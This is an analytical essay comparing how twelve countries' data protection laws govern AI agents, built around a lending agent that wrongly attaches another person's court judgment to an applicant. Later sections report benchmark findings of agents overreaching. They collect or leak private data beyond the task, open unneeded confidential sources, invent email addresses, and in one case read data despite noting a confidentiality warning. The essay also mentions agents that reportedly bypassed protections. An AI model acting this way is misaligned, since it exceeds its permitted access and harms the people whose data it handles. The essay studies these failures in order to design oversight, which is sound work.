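Suppose the agent attaches another person's court judgment to the applicant's profile, and the lender refuses the loan on 1 March. The applicant should first ask the lender for the data, a correction and a fresh decision. If that fails, the next steps are:

| | Nigeria | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the lender to provide the data | No unreasonable delay | 7 days | A reasonable time |
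| Complaint to the regulator | The regulator may investigate unless the complaint is frivolous or vexatious | Free, in writing or orally; the lender has 21 days to respond | In writing |
| Time limit for the regulator's decision | None | 90 days | None |
| Possible orders | Correct the breach, stop the processing, pay compensation, hand over profits, pay a penalty | Correct the breach, pay compensation; a penalty if the lender disobeys | Correct the breach or stop the processing; a fine if the lender disobeys |
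| Time for the lender to challenge an order in court | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |

Kenya has the clearest timetable, set partly by its *Data Protection (Complaints Handling Procedure and Enforcement) Regulations* (2022). If the applicant complains on 1 April, the regulator must acknowledge the complaint by 8 April and decide it by 30 June. It then has seven days to notify both sides. An enforcement notice must give the lender at least 21 days to comply, so even without an appeal, the applicant might wait until late July for a correction, which is too late for someone who needed the money for school fees in April.

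The lender will probably rely on the clerk. As in India, the applicant can avoid that dispute by invoking the duty to keep data accurate, which all three laws contain. Under Kenya's guidance, the right to correction includes review of any AI output based on the wrong data, so the lender would have to review the refusal as well as delete the judgment.

None of these laws clearly allows the regulator to order the lender to grant the loan. The applicant can also sue for damages in all three countries. Kenya's Act covers distress as well as financial loss. In South Africa, the applicant doesn't have to prove that the lender was careless, and can ask the regulator to bring the case.

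A Nigerian applicant may also be able to argue that an AI agent is the lender's "agent" under section 53, which makes a controller liable for the acts of "its agent or employees" that relate to its business. The drafters almost certainly meant human agents and companies, and a court would probably read the word that way. The argument makes little practical difference, because the lender already owes applicants a duty of care in how it processes their data.

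### Making a foreign supplier answer

The lender may reply that it can't explain the refusal because the agent's supplier, a California company with no African office, holds the logs. Nigeria's and Kenya's Acts cover companies abroad that process data about people in the country. But POPIA covers a foreign controller only if it uses equipment or other means in South Africa for more than forwarding data through the country, so a supplier whose servers are all abroad could dispute that it is covered.

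Kenya's regulator can add the supplier to the complaint and summon it to give evidence. Ignoring the summons without a reasonable excuse is an offence, but prosecution would have little effect on a company with no staff or assets in Kenya. Nigeria's regulator can order the supplier to produce documents.

Pressure on the lender is likely to work better. Kenya's regulator can suspend transfers of personal data abroad, which would cut the agent off from its supplier, and Nigeria's regulator can order the lender to stop the processing. In Kenya, the lender's contract with a processor must include rights of audit and inspection, so the lender should be able to demand the logs. If the contract lacks those rights, the lender has breached the regulations, regardless of whether the refusal was lawful.

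Regulators have a harder time acting against the supplier of a phone assistant because it serves users directly rather than through a local lender. Worldcoin had scanners and operators in Kenya, but users may only need to download an assistant. A supplier that earns enough from Nigerian or Kenyan users has a reason to respond to the regulator, as Meta did. Otherwise, the friend whose diagnosis the agent disclosed may win a decision that nobody can enforce.

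## The laws compared: purpose, decisions and enforcement

All twelve laws limit what a company may do with personal data through an agent, and all let people see and correct their data. They differ most on decisions an agent makes about people. Six give the person a right to refuse or contest the decision, Brazil's gives a right to a review, Australia's requires only a general disclosure, and four give no general right.

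| Law | Grounds for using data | New purposes | Automated decisions | Maximum penalty; largest so far | Regulator on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Ten legal bases | Compatible with the original | Review, perhaps by software | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50m per infraction; R$153.7m | No guidance; one sandbox company secures agents |
| India | Consent or a short list of uses | New consent or a listed use | No right | ₹250 crore; none yet | Nothing; the Board has no members |
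| China | Seven legal bases | Directly related; often new consent | Refusal and explanation | ¥50m or 5% of turnover; ¥8.026bn under three statutes | Policy opinions, security guidelines |
| South Korea | Different bases for each stage | Separate consent, or a reasonably related use | Refusal, with wide exceptions; explanation | 3% of revenue, 10% in some serious cases; KRW 624.7bn | Guidance due in December 2026 |
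| Hong Kong | Any lawful, related purpose | Directly related, or express consent | No general right | HK$1m and five years in prison for unlawfully supplying data for marketing in return for gain; HK$30,000, perhaps since exceeded | Guidance, August 2026 |
| Singapore | Consent, with wide exceptions | Consent or an exception | No right | S$1m or 10% of local turnover; S$750,000 | Framework, January 2026 |
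| United Kingdom | Seven legal bases | Compatible, or on a statutory list | Information, human intervention, contest | £17.5m or 4% of turnover; £20m | Early study; guidance promised |
| Japan | A stated purpose | Reasonably related, or consent | No right | ¥100m for ignoring an order; orders are rare | Nothing specific |
| Australia | Reasonable need; consent for sensitive data | Related and expected, or consent | Disclosure in the privacy policy | A$50m or more; A$5.8m | Nothing specific; disclosure guidance covers them |
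| Nigeria | Much like the GDPR | Compatible | Human intervention, contest | ₦10m or 2% of revenue; $32.8m, later settled | Nothing specific |
| Kenya | Much like the GDPR | Compatible | Written notice, new decision | KSh5m or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower; KSh5m | AI guidance that doesn't mention agents |
| South Africa | Much like the GDPR | Compatible | Representations | R10m; R5m | Nothing specific |

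### Reusing and combining data

Under almost all of these laws, the lender should get consent before making the insurance offer at step 7 of the lending task. This holds whether the local test is compatibility with the original purpose, a direct relation to it, or what the applicant would reasonably expect. Japan comes closest to allowing the offer without consent, because the lender can list insurance as a purpose from the start and only sector guidelines call for consent.

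The tests give different results in closer cases. Suppose the lender refused someone two years ago, that person applies again, and the agent retrieves the old application to look for inconsistencies. Developers use the term "grounding" for giving a model stored documents to base its answer on. Darapaneni and colleagues treat it as an open question, under both the GDPR and India's Act, whether such retrieval falls within the original purpose. If it doesn't, a British, Brazilian or Nigerian lender can still argue that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, but an Indian lender needs new consent or a listed use. A Korean lender should normally have destroyed the application long ago.

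Purpose rules do much less to stop an agent from combining data, because the bank feed, a court judgment and an old blog post can all serve the single purpose of deciding on the loan. The main obstacles are rules about notices and recipients. India requires an itemised list of data, China requires new consent if the means of processing or the categories of data change, and Japan and South Korea often require consent before another company may receive data for its own use. Under most of the other laws, the main limit is data minimisation, and the lender makes the first judgment about what data it needs.

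Fraud prevention is probably the most useful exception for a lender. India's Act lifts most duties from companies that use data to prevent or detect an offence, even if they fully automate the resulting decision. UK law doesn't require such companies to weigh the applicant's interests, but it doesn't let them fully automate the decision.

Legislators have also created exceptions for AI development. The upcoming South Korean and Japanese exceptions cover building a model, but not using an agent to apply it to a new applicant. Singapore's business improvement exception is broader and may let a lender work out which products suit a particular customer.

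### The same refusal under four kinds of law

Take the applicant whose profile contains a namesake's court judgment and whose refusal a clerk approved in nine seconds.

| Kind of law | Where | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse or contest | China, South Korea, UK, Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa | A person's involvement, except in South Korea (usually only an explanation) and South Africa (a hearing, perhaps by software) |
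| Right to a review | Brazil | Another decision, perhaps by a second agent |
| Disclosure only | Australia | Nothing about this refusal; the policy describes such decisions in general |
| No general right | India, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore | Nothing about the decision |

For this mistake, the four groups differ less than they appear to. The judgment belongs to somebody else, so the applicant can demand a correction under any of the twelve laws. The right over decisions also requires a new decision, which the right to correction alone usually doesn't.

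The differences are much larger if the agent's data is accurate. Suppose the agent refused the applicant because people in the same neighbourhood often default. There is nothing to correct, so an applicant in India, Japan, Hong Kong or Singapore has no real argument under data protection law, and an Australian applicant learns at most that the lender uses such data. A British applicant can insist that a member of staff review the case. The reviewer might still refuse the loan, but would have to consider whether the neighbourhood's record is relevant to this applicant.

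In Brazil and all six countries in the first group, the right covers only solely automated decisions, so the lender will argue that the clerk's involvement means it doesn't apply. That defence plainly fails under the UK's test and probably fails under Kenya's guidance. Elsewhere the point is unsettled. So of the twelve laws, only the UK's clearly gets this applicant a person's attention, though Kenya's probably does too. Australia's disclosure duty gives the applicant very little, but the lender can't avoid it by adding a clerk, since it applies whenever the agent's recommendation is a key factor.

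In the November 2026 article *The ADM moment*, Min predicts that privacy law's rules on automated decision-making, rather than AI statutes, will be central to regulating agents. Min's examples are Australia and California, where from January 2027 companies must give notice before using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, explain the outcome, and offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person. The prediction also fits the UK, but it fits India and Japan badly because they have no such rules. China, meanwhile, has written policy specifically for agents.

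### Most of what an agent does is not a decision

Even strong rights over automated decisions don't cover most of an agent's work. In one run of the lending task, the agent may make dozens of tool calls but only one decision. Sending an email, deleting a file or moving an appointment usually has no legal or similarly serious effect on anyone, so these rights don't let anyone refuse it, contest it or have it reviewed. Brazil's law also covers profiles, and Australia's covers steps that contribute substantially and directly to a decision, but neither provision covers a misdirected email.

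Other duties still apply if the act involves personal data. If an agent emails an applicant's bank summary to the wrong address, it has disclosed personal data, and the lender may have to answer for poor security and report the breach. But the applicant had no right to have a person check the email before it was sent, and a correction can't undo the disclosure. If the agent deletes a file that contains nobody's personal data, data protection law doesn't apply, however important the file was.

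Darapaneni and colleagues call the legal analysis "the simplest and the least adequate" when a system places an order, files a return or closes an account. The analysis is simple because someone has plainly used the data and the controller is responsible, but inadequate because the rules concern the data and the harm often comes from the act. Closing someone's account may well also count as a decision.

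Hong Kong's guidance and China's Opinions, both non-binding, go further than the statutes by calling for human control over some actions that aren't legal decisions. Such control was already common practice among the organisations in the South Korean survey.

Spain's regulator uses a test called the "rule of 2". *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes it as saying that an agent should have human oversight if it combines processing untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action affecting people. Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that any two of the three call for a high-risk assessment. The lender's agent has all three because it reads web pages anyone could have written, sees payments to a clinic and grants loans alone. A phone assistant that tells a restaurant about a friend's illness also has all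 three, although nobody has made a legally significant decision about the friend. The test suits agents better than the statutory rights do because it depends on what the agent can do and the operator can apply it before the agent acts.

### Penalties against their limits

The maximum penalties are hard to compare directly. South Korea's fine against Coupang, about $409 million, is more than 10,000 times the most that Kenya's regulator can impose in one penalty notice. It is more useful to ask how much of the available maximum each regulator has used:

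| Country | Largest penalty | Approximate share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | KSh5m | 100% |
| Singapore | S$750,000 | 75% |
| Brazil | R$153.7m | 61% |
| South Africa | R5m | 50% |
| South Korea | KRW 624.7bn | 47% |
| Nigeria | $32.8m | 1% |

The Korean figure compares 1.4% of Coupang's revenue with the ordinary 3% ceiling. The Nigerian figure is based on the assumption that the ceiling covers Meta's worldwide revenue. South Africa's regulator has fined two departments R5 million each but lost one of the cases on appeal.

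Where the maximum fine is a low fixed amount, regulators tend to impose fines that are a large share of it, so in Kenya the maximum seems to limit fines more than any reluctance by the regulator. But raising the maximum doesn't necessarily lead to larger fines. Singapore's Commission can now fine a large company up to 10% of its local turnover, and in 2025 it fined a casino resort S$315,000.

None of the largest penalties appears to concern an automated decision. Several were for poor security, and others concerned advertising, children's data or unlawful collection. Unlawful collection is the closest of these to what a badly restricted agent does, but a penalty for it may be harder to defend than one for a leak. In November 2026 a South Korean court suspended the part of Coupang's fine that concerned collection, about KRW 200 billion, according to headlines from ZDNet Korea. A day earlier,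 a court had kept in force the larger part, which was for the leak.

### Staff, orders and reach

Staff per head of population would be a poor guide to what regulators can do about agents, because Brazil's regulator also supervises children's online safety, Singapore's also regulates the media, and in China ministries and local governments share the work. Comparing the extremes is still useful. India plans a Board of five members for more than 1.4 billion people, or one for roughly every 290 million, and has not appointed any of them. Kenya's regulator has eight regional offices for about 55 million people.

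Caseloads matter more. The example lender refuses 48,000 people a year. If it operated in Kenya and 1% of them complained, the Kenyan regulator would receive 480 complaints a year about one company. By January 2026, that regulator had issued 441 formal decisions and settlements in total. No regulator in that position can examine an agent's refusals one at a time, so it would have to investigate the system that produced them.

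An order to stop is therefore often more effective than a fine. Brazil's regulator set out its findings against TikTok's parent company in 2024 but did not fine the company until August 2026. Over that period, the lender's agent would have handled about 200,000 applications or more. By contrast, the order that stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' posts took effect at once.

Regulators in Brazil, China, Singapore, the UK, Nigeria and South Africa can all order a company to stop using data, and Hong Kong's regulator can order a company to correct a breach. India's Board will be able to issue directions from May 2027, if it has members by then. Kenya's regulator can suspend data transfers abroad, and a Kenyan court ordered Worldcoin to delete its data.

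The laws of Brazil, India, China and Japan cover foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the country. Nigeria's and Kenya's cover those that process data about people there, while South Africa's test depends on whether the company uses equipment in the country. Whether a regulator can enforce an order against a foreign company depends less on these differences than on whether the company has something to lose locally. If it doesn't, as may be true of a phone assistant's supplier, the regulator needs help from the country where the company is based.

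### Joint action by regulators

The Global Privacy Assembly is the obvious place to arrange such help. It has more than 140 member authorities from over 90 countries, according to *GPA 2025* (2025) by FPF, a privacy think tank. According to *AI and Education*, from the French regulator CNIL, the Assembly adopted a resolution on agentic AI at its conference in Brussels in November 2026. This followed its 2025 resolution on human oversight. Its resolutions don't bind companies or create new powers, but a regulator with no guidance of its own, such as Nigeria's or South Africa's, could use one as a starting point.

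Regulators have also issued joint statements in smaller groups. CADE's *Twenty data protection authorities commit to trustworthy data governance for AI* reports that twenty of them committed in September 2025 to clarifying the legal bases for using data in AI and to cooperating more closely. In February 2026, 61 authorities signed a statement on realistic AI images of identifiable people, according to *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks* (2026) from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. Regulators can probably agree more easily about fake images, where the harm is visible, than about an agent's choice of court register.

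A bilateral agreement may help more in an actual case. According to 방 (2026), in *개보위, 중남미 첫 브라질 개인정보 감독기구와 협약*, the South Korean and Brazilian regulators signed one on 15 November 2026 that includes exchanging information on violations. If lenders in both countries used the same agent and it sent summaries to an undisclosed recipient, one regulator could share its findings so that the other wouldn't have to start from scratch. The agreement doesn't let either regulator give orders in the other's country.

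Regulators are also training each other. In June, regulators from South Korea, the UK, Brazil, Croatia and Ghana compared their AI policies in a webinar, and a session on investigating AI was due later in the year (PIPC (2026)). At the Brussels conference, a panel with speakers from Brazil, East Africa and South Korea discussed how new and smaller authorities can be effective. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reports that regulators also relaunched a network for Commonwealth countries, co-chaired by the Isle of Man and Mauritius.

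Regulators do not appear to have jointly investigated an agent so far. By contrast, Ireland's Data Protection Commission secured commitments from several large technology companies not to train AI on private messages after only a few weeks of talks about agents. Regulators elsewhere may benefit if those companies apply the same policy worldwide, but the companies made the commitments under EU law and are not obliged to extend them.

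### Do these laws fit agents?

Some scholars see a basic mismatch between data protection law and AI agents. Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen call consent and purpose limitation obsolete for agents, and think the line between personal and non-personal data collapses because agents draw on so much context. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more modestly that agents make it difficult for a controller to specify before launch what data it will use and why, as an impact assessment under EU law requires. South Korea's regulator makes a similar argument about consent.

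Most regulators that have written about agents start from the existing rules. According to Egemenoglu's summary, the data protection authorities of Turkey, the UK and Spain and the EU's own supervisor agree that autonomy doesn't remove any duty, though it makes them harder to fulfil. The Turkish authority comes closest to the critics. In its March 2026 guidance, it warns that an agent may bring in data nobody foresaw, and that a controller may have to keep reassessing whether its original legal basis still holds.

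*Mind The Gap* (2026) defends the existing rules more aggressively and criticises the ICO for conceding too much. It argues that an agent has no purpose of its own that could become too broad, and that its developer's instructions and the tools it may use strictly limit what it can do. On this view, if an agent reads more than it needs, the developer failed to restrict its access.

Fenwick and colleagues take their examples from the GDPR and California, but the criticism of consent applies most strongly to India's law, which gives companies few alternatives to consent. In most of the other countries, a lender can rely on a contract, a legitimate interest or a stated purpose for much of its agent's work. Purpose limitation also works reasonably well in the lender's case, because all the laws in the table treat a loan decision and an insurance offer as different purposes.

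The point about non-personal data is harder to dismiss, but if an agent can connect almost anything to a person, then more data is personal and the laws cover more of what the agent does. However, a company may not know beforehand which of its files the laws cover. For example, agents often store memories as embeddings, lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning, and Darapaneni and colleagues consider it unsettled when embeddings count as anonymous. A lender in Hong Kong or Singapore needs to know this if it wants to keep anonymised records for training.

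*Mind The Gap* is right that the lender can solve many of its problems with permissions. In South Korea, the unrestricted agent needed seven consents for steps 2 to 5, and the restricted agent needed none. Reed and colleagues support this approach with a legal argument that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough and that the controller must restrict the agent by technical means. They cite a data protection ruling that deploying an AI without such restrictions breaches the controller's duty.

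But permissions aren't as strict a limit as the paper assumes. The ICO has questioned developers about agents that reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. And an agent that stays within its permissions can still infer an illness from a payment it was allowed to read. Holding the developer responsible doesn't make the agent predictable. Reed and colleagues note that methods for correcting unwanted behaviour in autonomous systems are still being researched.

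The regulators' position is sound on duties but much weaker on remedies. Each of the twelve laws already limits collection, reuse and careless handling, and none excuses a company because its agent chose the action. But existing principles don't entitle an Indian or Japanese applicant to a second decision if the statute doesn't provide one, and they don't make an email a decision that someone can contest.

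South Korea's regulator will apply the current law in its coming guidance, but its chair, Song Kyung Hee, has said that some aspects of agents don't clearly fit that law or need a fresh look (안). She also wants any new rules to be consistent with those abroad, because few agent services operate only in South Korea. The country's data protection plan for 2027 to 2029 moves towards rules in proportion to risk, according to *개보위, AI 시대 개인정보 청사진 공개* (서, 2026). Kim, who ran the survey of organisations, also prefers guidance that varies with an agent's autonomy and risk over a uniform set of rules (최).

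The mismatch is most serious for the personal assistant, because its supplier can't fix one purpose and a short list of tools in advance, as a lender can. The supplier also couldn't realistically collect the consents that the Chinese, South Korean and Indian laws seem to require from people like the friend with coeliac disease. No regulator in the twelve jurisdictions appears to have penalised a supplier for reading such a message without consent.

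## What the laws require of those who oversee agents

A company that runs an agent has to turn its legal duties into access permissions, filters, approval steps and records. The twelve laws mostly state the duties and let the company choose how to meet them, so most of the detail comes from regulators' advice.

| Legal duty | Control for an agent | What statutes require | What regulators only advise |
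|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Access rights for one task at a time | Limits on new purposes, under all twelve laws | Minimum access rights (Hong Kong, Singapore); a purpose for each stage (UK) |
| Data minimisation | Filters on what enters the model | Limits on collection, under all twelve laws | No access merely in case data proves useful (UK, Hong Kong) |
| Rights over decisions | Approval points and a way to reverse an action | Human intervention or a new decision in the UK, Nigeria and Kenya; weaker or narrower rights in Brazil, China, South Korea and South Africa | Approval before risky actions (Hong Kong, China, Singapore) |
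| Accountability | Logs | Logs for at least a year in India; records of processing in Brazil and China | A log of each action (Hong Kong) |
| Deletion | Memory that staff can search and erase | Erasure once the purpose ends, in India, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, among others | Maximum periods for agent memory (Hong Kong) |
| Duties over suppliers | A list of permitted tools | Contracts or supervision in India, China, South Korea, Japan and Kenya; named recipients in China | Closer control of outside tools (China) |

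India's rule on logs comes closest to prescribing a control. Elsewhere, a company may ignore the advice if it can meet the duty in another way. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, describes many of these controls in detail. Its guidance concerns EU law and is not binding in the twelve countries, but the duties are similar enough for a lender there to draw on it.

### Turning duties into settings

The lender's agent could have one account that opens everything, or it could receive new permissions for each task. With separate permissions, its access to an applicant's bank feed expires when the lender decides on the loan, so it can't open the feed when the insurance task starts at step 7.

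Such permissions are only as narrow as the purpose behind them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore proposes tying the limit to the task the user authorised, not to a purpose written by the company. That would suit a phone assistant, but it would help a loan applicant less, because the user who authorises the agent's task is the lender.

Minimisation can also vary from step to step. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers emails, which doesn't need the recipient's name to check the grammar or an analysis of the text to send the message. In the lending task, ordinary software could pass on the salary payments and drop the rest of the bank feed, so that data about the clinic never reaches the model. To do this, the lender must first label its data and establish what the task requires. It can settle those requirements once for loans, but nobody has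 settled them for open-ended requests such as "sort out dinner on Friday".

Rights over decisions mostly apply after the decision is made, so the statutes require a way to change the result more often than they require approval beforehand. The UK's restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data are an exception. Approval points are most useful before actions that can't be undone. The lender can reverse a refusal by granting the loan, but it can't recall a summary that the agent has sent abroad. The AEPD would also let users set their own approval points, such as for purchases above a certain amount. For other actions, a delay may be enough. If the lender held refusal emails for a day, staff could correct some mistakes before the applicant saw them.

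Agent memory is difficult to erase because an entry may not name the person it describes. A search for the applicant's name would miss "The applicant at 14 Hill Road is probably getting divorced". The lender should attach a case number to every entry when the agent writes it. The AEPD recommends separate memories for different activities, expiry dates for unused entries and a search for stored passwords that the agent no longer needs. It also distinguishes switching memory off from telling the agent to disregard what it has stored.

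A list of permitted tools helps the lender meet the notice and supervision duties in China and Japan, and it blocks calls to services that the model has made up. But the lender has to keep checking the list, because online suppliers often change their terms or their product without warning.

### Measuring whether agents keep to a purpose

All these controls cost money. Writing "use only the data you need" in the agent's instructions would be much cheaper, and several research groups have tested how well that works.

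*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on 246 tasks, using working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and GitLab, where programmers share code. The agents used models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 generations. Each task came with a chat or document that mixed useful facts with irrelevant private ones. In one example, an agent commenting on a proposed code change mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. Privacy instructions with worked examples reduced such leaks, but every agent then completed fewer tasks. Most of the reduction was in forum posts. For comments on code, at least one agent leaked in 10 of 20 tasks without the instructions and in 11 with them.

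That test covered what agents send out, but data protection law also limits what they collect. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested collection by ten agents in 1,182 cases. In a typical case, an agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, including the national identity number and home address. All ten agents collected more data than the task required, in 7% to 52% of cases, and those that completed more tasks tended to collect more. A privacy instruction given to five of the agents removed less than half of each one's excess collection.

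*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave five openly available models a choice of sources for the same fact. For instance, an agent booking a ride from an airport could ask the user for the terminal, check a public flight page or open a private travel account that also held passport details. The models opened the confidential source in 30% of runs, although they never needed to. Telling them to prefer the least intrusive source barely changed this rate, labelling each source by how intrusive it was helped somewhat more, and doing both halved it.

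*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) examined individual tool calls by three older models in 20 everyday tasks. A user might ask about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent would send the weather service the name and address of a cancer centre when the city was enough. The paper proposes a filter that rewrites each call before the agent sends it.

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further test, using web forms with fields for information the user hadn't supplied. Agents often looked for it in other records they could access, then submitted more than the task required, including details of relatives and travelling companions. Some agents made up an email address instead, which creates a problem under the rules on accuracy. Strict written limits reduced the disclosures in most scenarios, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. A separate check that cleared unauthorised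 fields just before submission worked much better.

| Test | What the researchers measured | No instruction | Privacy instruction | Further measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | Tasks that revealed irrelevant private facts | 10–46% | 6–18% | |
| Zhang and colleagues, five agents | Cases with data beyond the task | 11–48% | 7–36% | |
| Biéchy and colleagues | Runs that opened an unneeded confidential source | 30% | 29% | 15% with labels as well |
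| Li and Xu | Tool calls with unnecessary private data | 81–88% | 36–76% | Filter cut a privacy score by 81–92% |
| Cheong and colleagues, three models | Average score for excess disclosure about the user | 32% | | 1% with a check before submission |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be compared with each other, but in each row a substantial share of the problem remained despite the instructions. If the lender's agent behaved like the models in the third row, it would open a confidential record it didn't need for about 2,900 of its 10,000 monthly applicants, even when instructed not to.

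Newer models are better at finishing tasks, but they still share private information with tools that don't need it. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 1,150 invented business workflows. The agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, but they sent private facts to tools that didn't need them in 17% to 29% of the cases where they could have. The rate was about 18% for the agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

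Support tickets had the highest leak rate, at 51%. Leaks often came through free-text boxes such as descriptions and notes. The agent's summary in step 4 of the lending task is also free text, so the lender could replace it with a form that has fields for income, length of employment and loan size, and no box for remarks.

### What the numbers imply for the lender

A written instruction to an agent is weak evidence of compliance. South Korean law requires the lender to prove that it collected only the minimum data, and Hong Kong law requires it to take all practicable steps to keep data secure. A lender that relied on a prompt would struggle to explain why it hadn't also restricted the agent's account. These requirements seem to strengthen Reed and colleagues' argument for technical restrictions.

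Technical limits have weaknesses too. Zharmagambetov and colleagues used a second language model to strip private facts from the material beforehand, with unsatisfactory results. Li and Xu's filter relies on detection software that caught between 43% and 70% of sensitive items, depending on the type. Their score also counts detected items, so the real reduction in exposure may be smaller than the table suggests.

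The check before submission can prevent disclosure but not collection, because the agent has already read the records by the time the check runs. The twelve laws limit both. The most reliable limits are probably those that need no judgement during the run, such as an account that can open only salary payments. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend restricting the fields an agent can request, so that data it doesn't need never enters the model.

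Instructions are still worth having because they take almost no effort to add, and they worked much better with labels than alone. But the lender shouldn't rely on them for anything it would have to defend before a regulator.

None of these figures describes a whole run of the lending task. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, found that every benchmark it examined tested only one place where data can leak, such as a tool call or the agent's memory. The lender's agent uses a bank feed, a web search, an outside tool and memory in one run. If each of these four had an independent 10% chance of leaking data, about a third of runs would have at least one leak.

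### Logs that someone must delete

A log of what an agent did with an applicant's data is itself personal data, so the lender has to protect it, disclose it on request and eventually delete it. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes in its summary of the Spanish guidance that logs help auditors but that excessive ones create risks, including intrusive monitoring. The log also contains personal data about staff, such as an entry showing that the clerk spent nine seconds on a refusal.

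The laws also differ on how long to keep logs. India and China set minimum periods, while South Korea normally requires logs to be destroyed promptly after a refusal. An agent serving all three countries would need a separate retention setting for each.

Logging a reference to each document instead of its contents, as the lender might do in Hong Kong, solves only part of the problem. Once the lender deletes the bank feed, an auditor can still see that the agent read six salary payments at 10:42, but can't check whether it read them correctly. The AEPD suggests recording all the inputs and the model's random settings so that staff can repeat a decision. This would help auditors greatly, but it means keeping nearly everything the agent saw.

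A sensible compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The lender could keep a bare record of times, tools and types of data for years, keep the contents in a locked archive until the main deadlines for complaints have passed, and clear agent memory soon after the decision. For components that several activities share, such as the model, the AEPD recommends logging only the source and type of each request. The contents go into the log of the relevant activity, which has its own deletion date.

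### Erasing the evidence

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant on 1 March, clears the agent's memory on 31 March and receives a complaint on 10 April. The agent had mistakenly attached a namesake's court judgment to the applicant's profile. The application and the bank feed may still be on file, but they don't contain that mistake. The lender should therefore save a copy of the profile when it makes the decision and store it where the agent can't retrieve it.

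A deletion request from the applicant can do the same damage, because a lender that complies at once may destroy the only proof that the applicant was wronged. The lender would do better to send the applicant a copy first and explain what deletion would remove. Where the law allows, it can also offer to block the data from further use instead of erasing it.

A dishonest lender might want to delete profiles quickly, since an applicant can't easily contest a profile that no longer exists. The rules on proof in Brazil and China discourage this because they can require the lender to prove its case, which would be very difficult without logs. In countries without such rules, fast deletion may help the lender.

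The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own logs, and ideally shouldn't write them either. Hu and colleagues judged their agents by what the receiving systems had recorded, and ignored the models' own reports of what they had sent. A lender can do the same by having each tool log the requests it receives.

### How many approvals can one person give?

Regulators worry that people who receive too many requests will approve them without thinking, but none of the six experiments described above measured whether this happens. Cheong and colleagues assumed that users don't intervene during a task, and Biéchy and colleagues left measuring the burden on users to future research. A lender therefore can't use these experiments to predict at what point its approvers will stop reading the requests.

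If the agent asked for approval three times per application, an employee working 150 hours a month would have at most 18 seconds for each of the 30,000 requests. If it asked only about the 200 most unusual cases, the same employee could spend up to 45 minutes on each. The AEPD lists time among the things a reviewer needs for every decision, and recommends regular audits of whether human supervision works.

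The timing of approval requests matters as well as their number. Cheong and colleagues argue that approval just before submission comes too late, because the user sees a form that already looks complete. They would rather people controlled which sources the agent opens. A request to open the applicant's full bank history is also easier to judge than a finished summary, since the clerk only has to ask whether the loan decision requires it.

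In an experiment by Biéchy and colleagues, the models opened confidential sources in 45% of runs when the user was unavailable, compared with 30% otherwise. The rate for the model that had seemed most careful rose from 10% to 42%, apparently because it had been relying on the user for answers. An unanswered request should therefore stop the task. If the agent can carry on by another route, an approver who is too busy to answer is worse than none, because the lender will believe that somebody is in control.

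### Harms without personal data

Data protection law does not apply to an agent that places a ruinous order for stock or leaks a secret formula if no personal data is involved. The AEPD excludes such uses from its guidance, giving the example of a system of agents that interprets unusual movements in the S&P 500 share index. If such a system led a fund to sell at the wrong moment, the losses could far exceed those from one refused loan, but a data protection regulator would have no role.

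Other laws may apply, including those on contracts, negligence, financial markets and computer misuse. They generally don't require the same records and access limits that data protection law encourages. A company might therefore supervise an agent that reads job applications more closely than one that controls its warehouse, even if the warehouse agent can do more damage.

### Harms to groups

Groups are harder to protect because these laws give rights to individuals. Suppose the lender normally refuses 40% of applicants, but its agent refuses 46% of the 500 who apply each month from one district. That is 30 extra refusals a month, but no applicant can show that theirs was one of them. Each file may be accurate and each refusal defensible on its own. The pattern appears only in the totals, which are usually not personal data if they identify nobody.

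The exceptions for AI development may widen this gap. Japan's exception will require results to describe general patterns, not individuals, which protects the people whose records went into the model. But a general pattern could still lead the agent to mark down everyone in the district, including people whose data the developer never had.

A few rules address effects on groups as well as individuals. China requires the results of automated decisions to be fair. Kenya's guidance calls for regular audits of credit scoring for bias, and Brazil's regulator may audit a system for discrimination. Impact assessments could also cover effects on groups if the people writing them thought to include those effects. But a lender can test for ethnic bias reliably only if it knows, or can estimate, its applicants' ethnicity, and the rules on sensitive data discourage it from collecting that information.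 Australia, India and Japan leave most of this problem to other laws.

### Do these controls restrain an agent that exceeds its instructions?

Agents already showed mild disobedience in the tests above. Some of Zhang and colleagues' cases contained a confidentiality warning. Five of the ten agents were more likely to reveal information in those cases than in the rest, though the two sets of cases differed in other ways. GPT-5.1 noted the warning in its written reasoning and read the data anyway. The agents were trying to finish the job, with no attacker or harmful goal involved.

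Several privacy controls would limit such an agent whatever its reasons. It can't misuse a mailbox that its account can't access, or send files to a service that the network blocks. The AEPD also recommends isolated environments, alerts when an agent tries to gain extra permissions, and circuit breakers, which automatically stop a run if the agent enters an endless loop, reads data in bulk or departs from its goal. These measures help against almost any kind of overreach, so a company that takes data protection seriously will probably have a safer agent overall.

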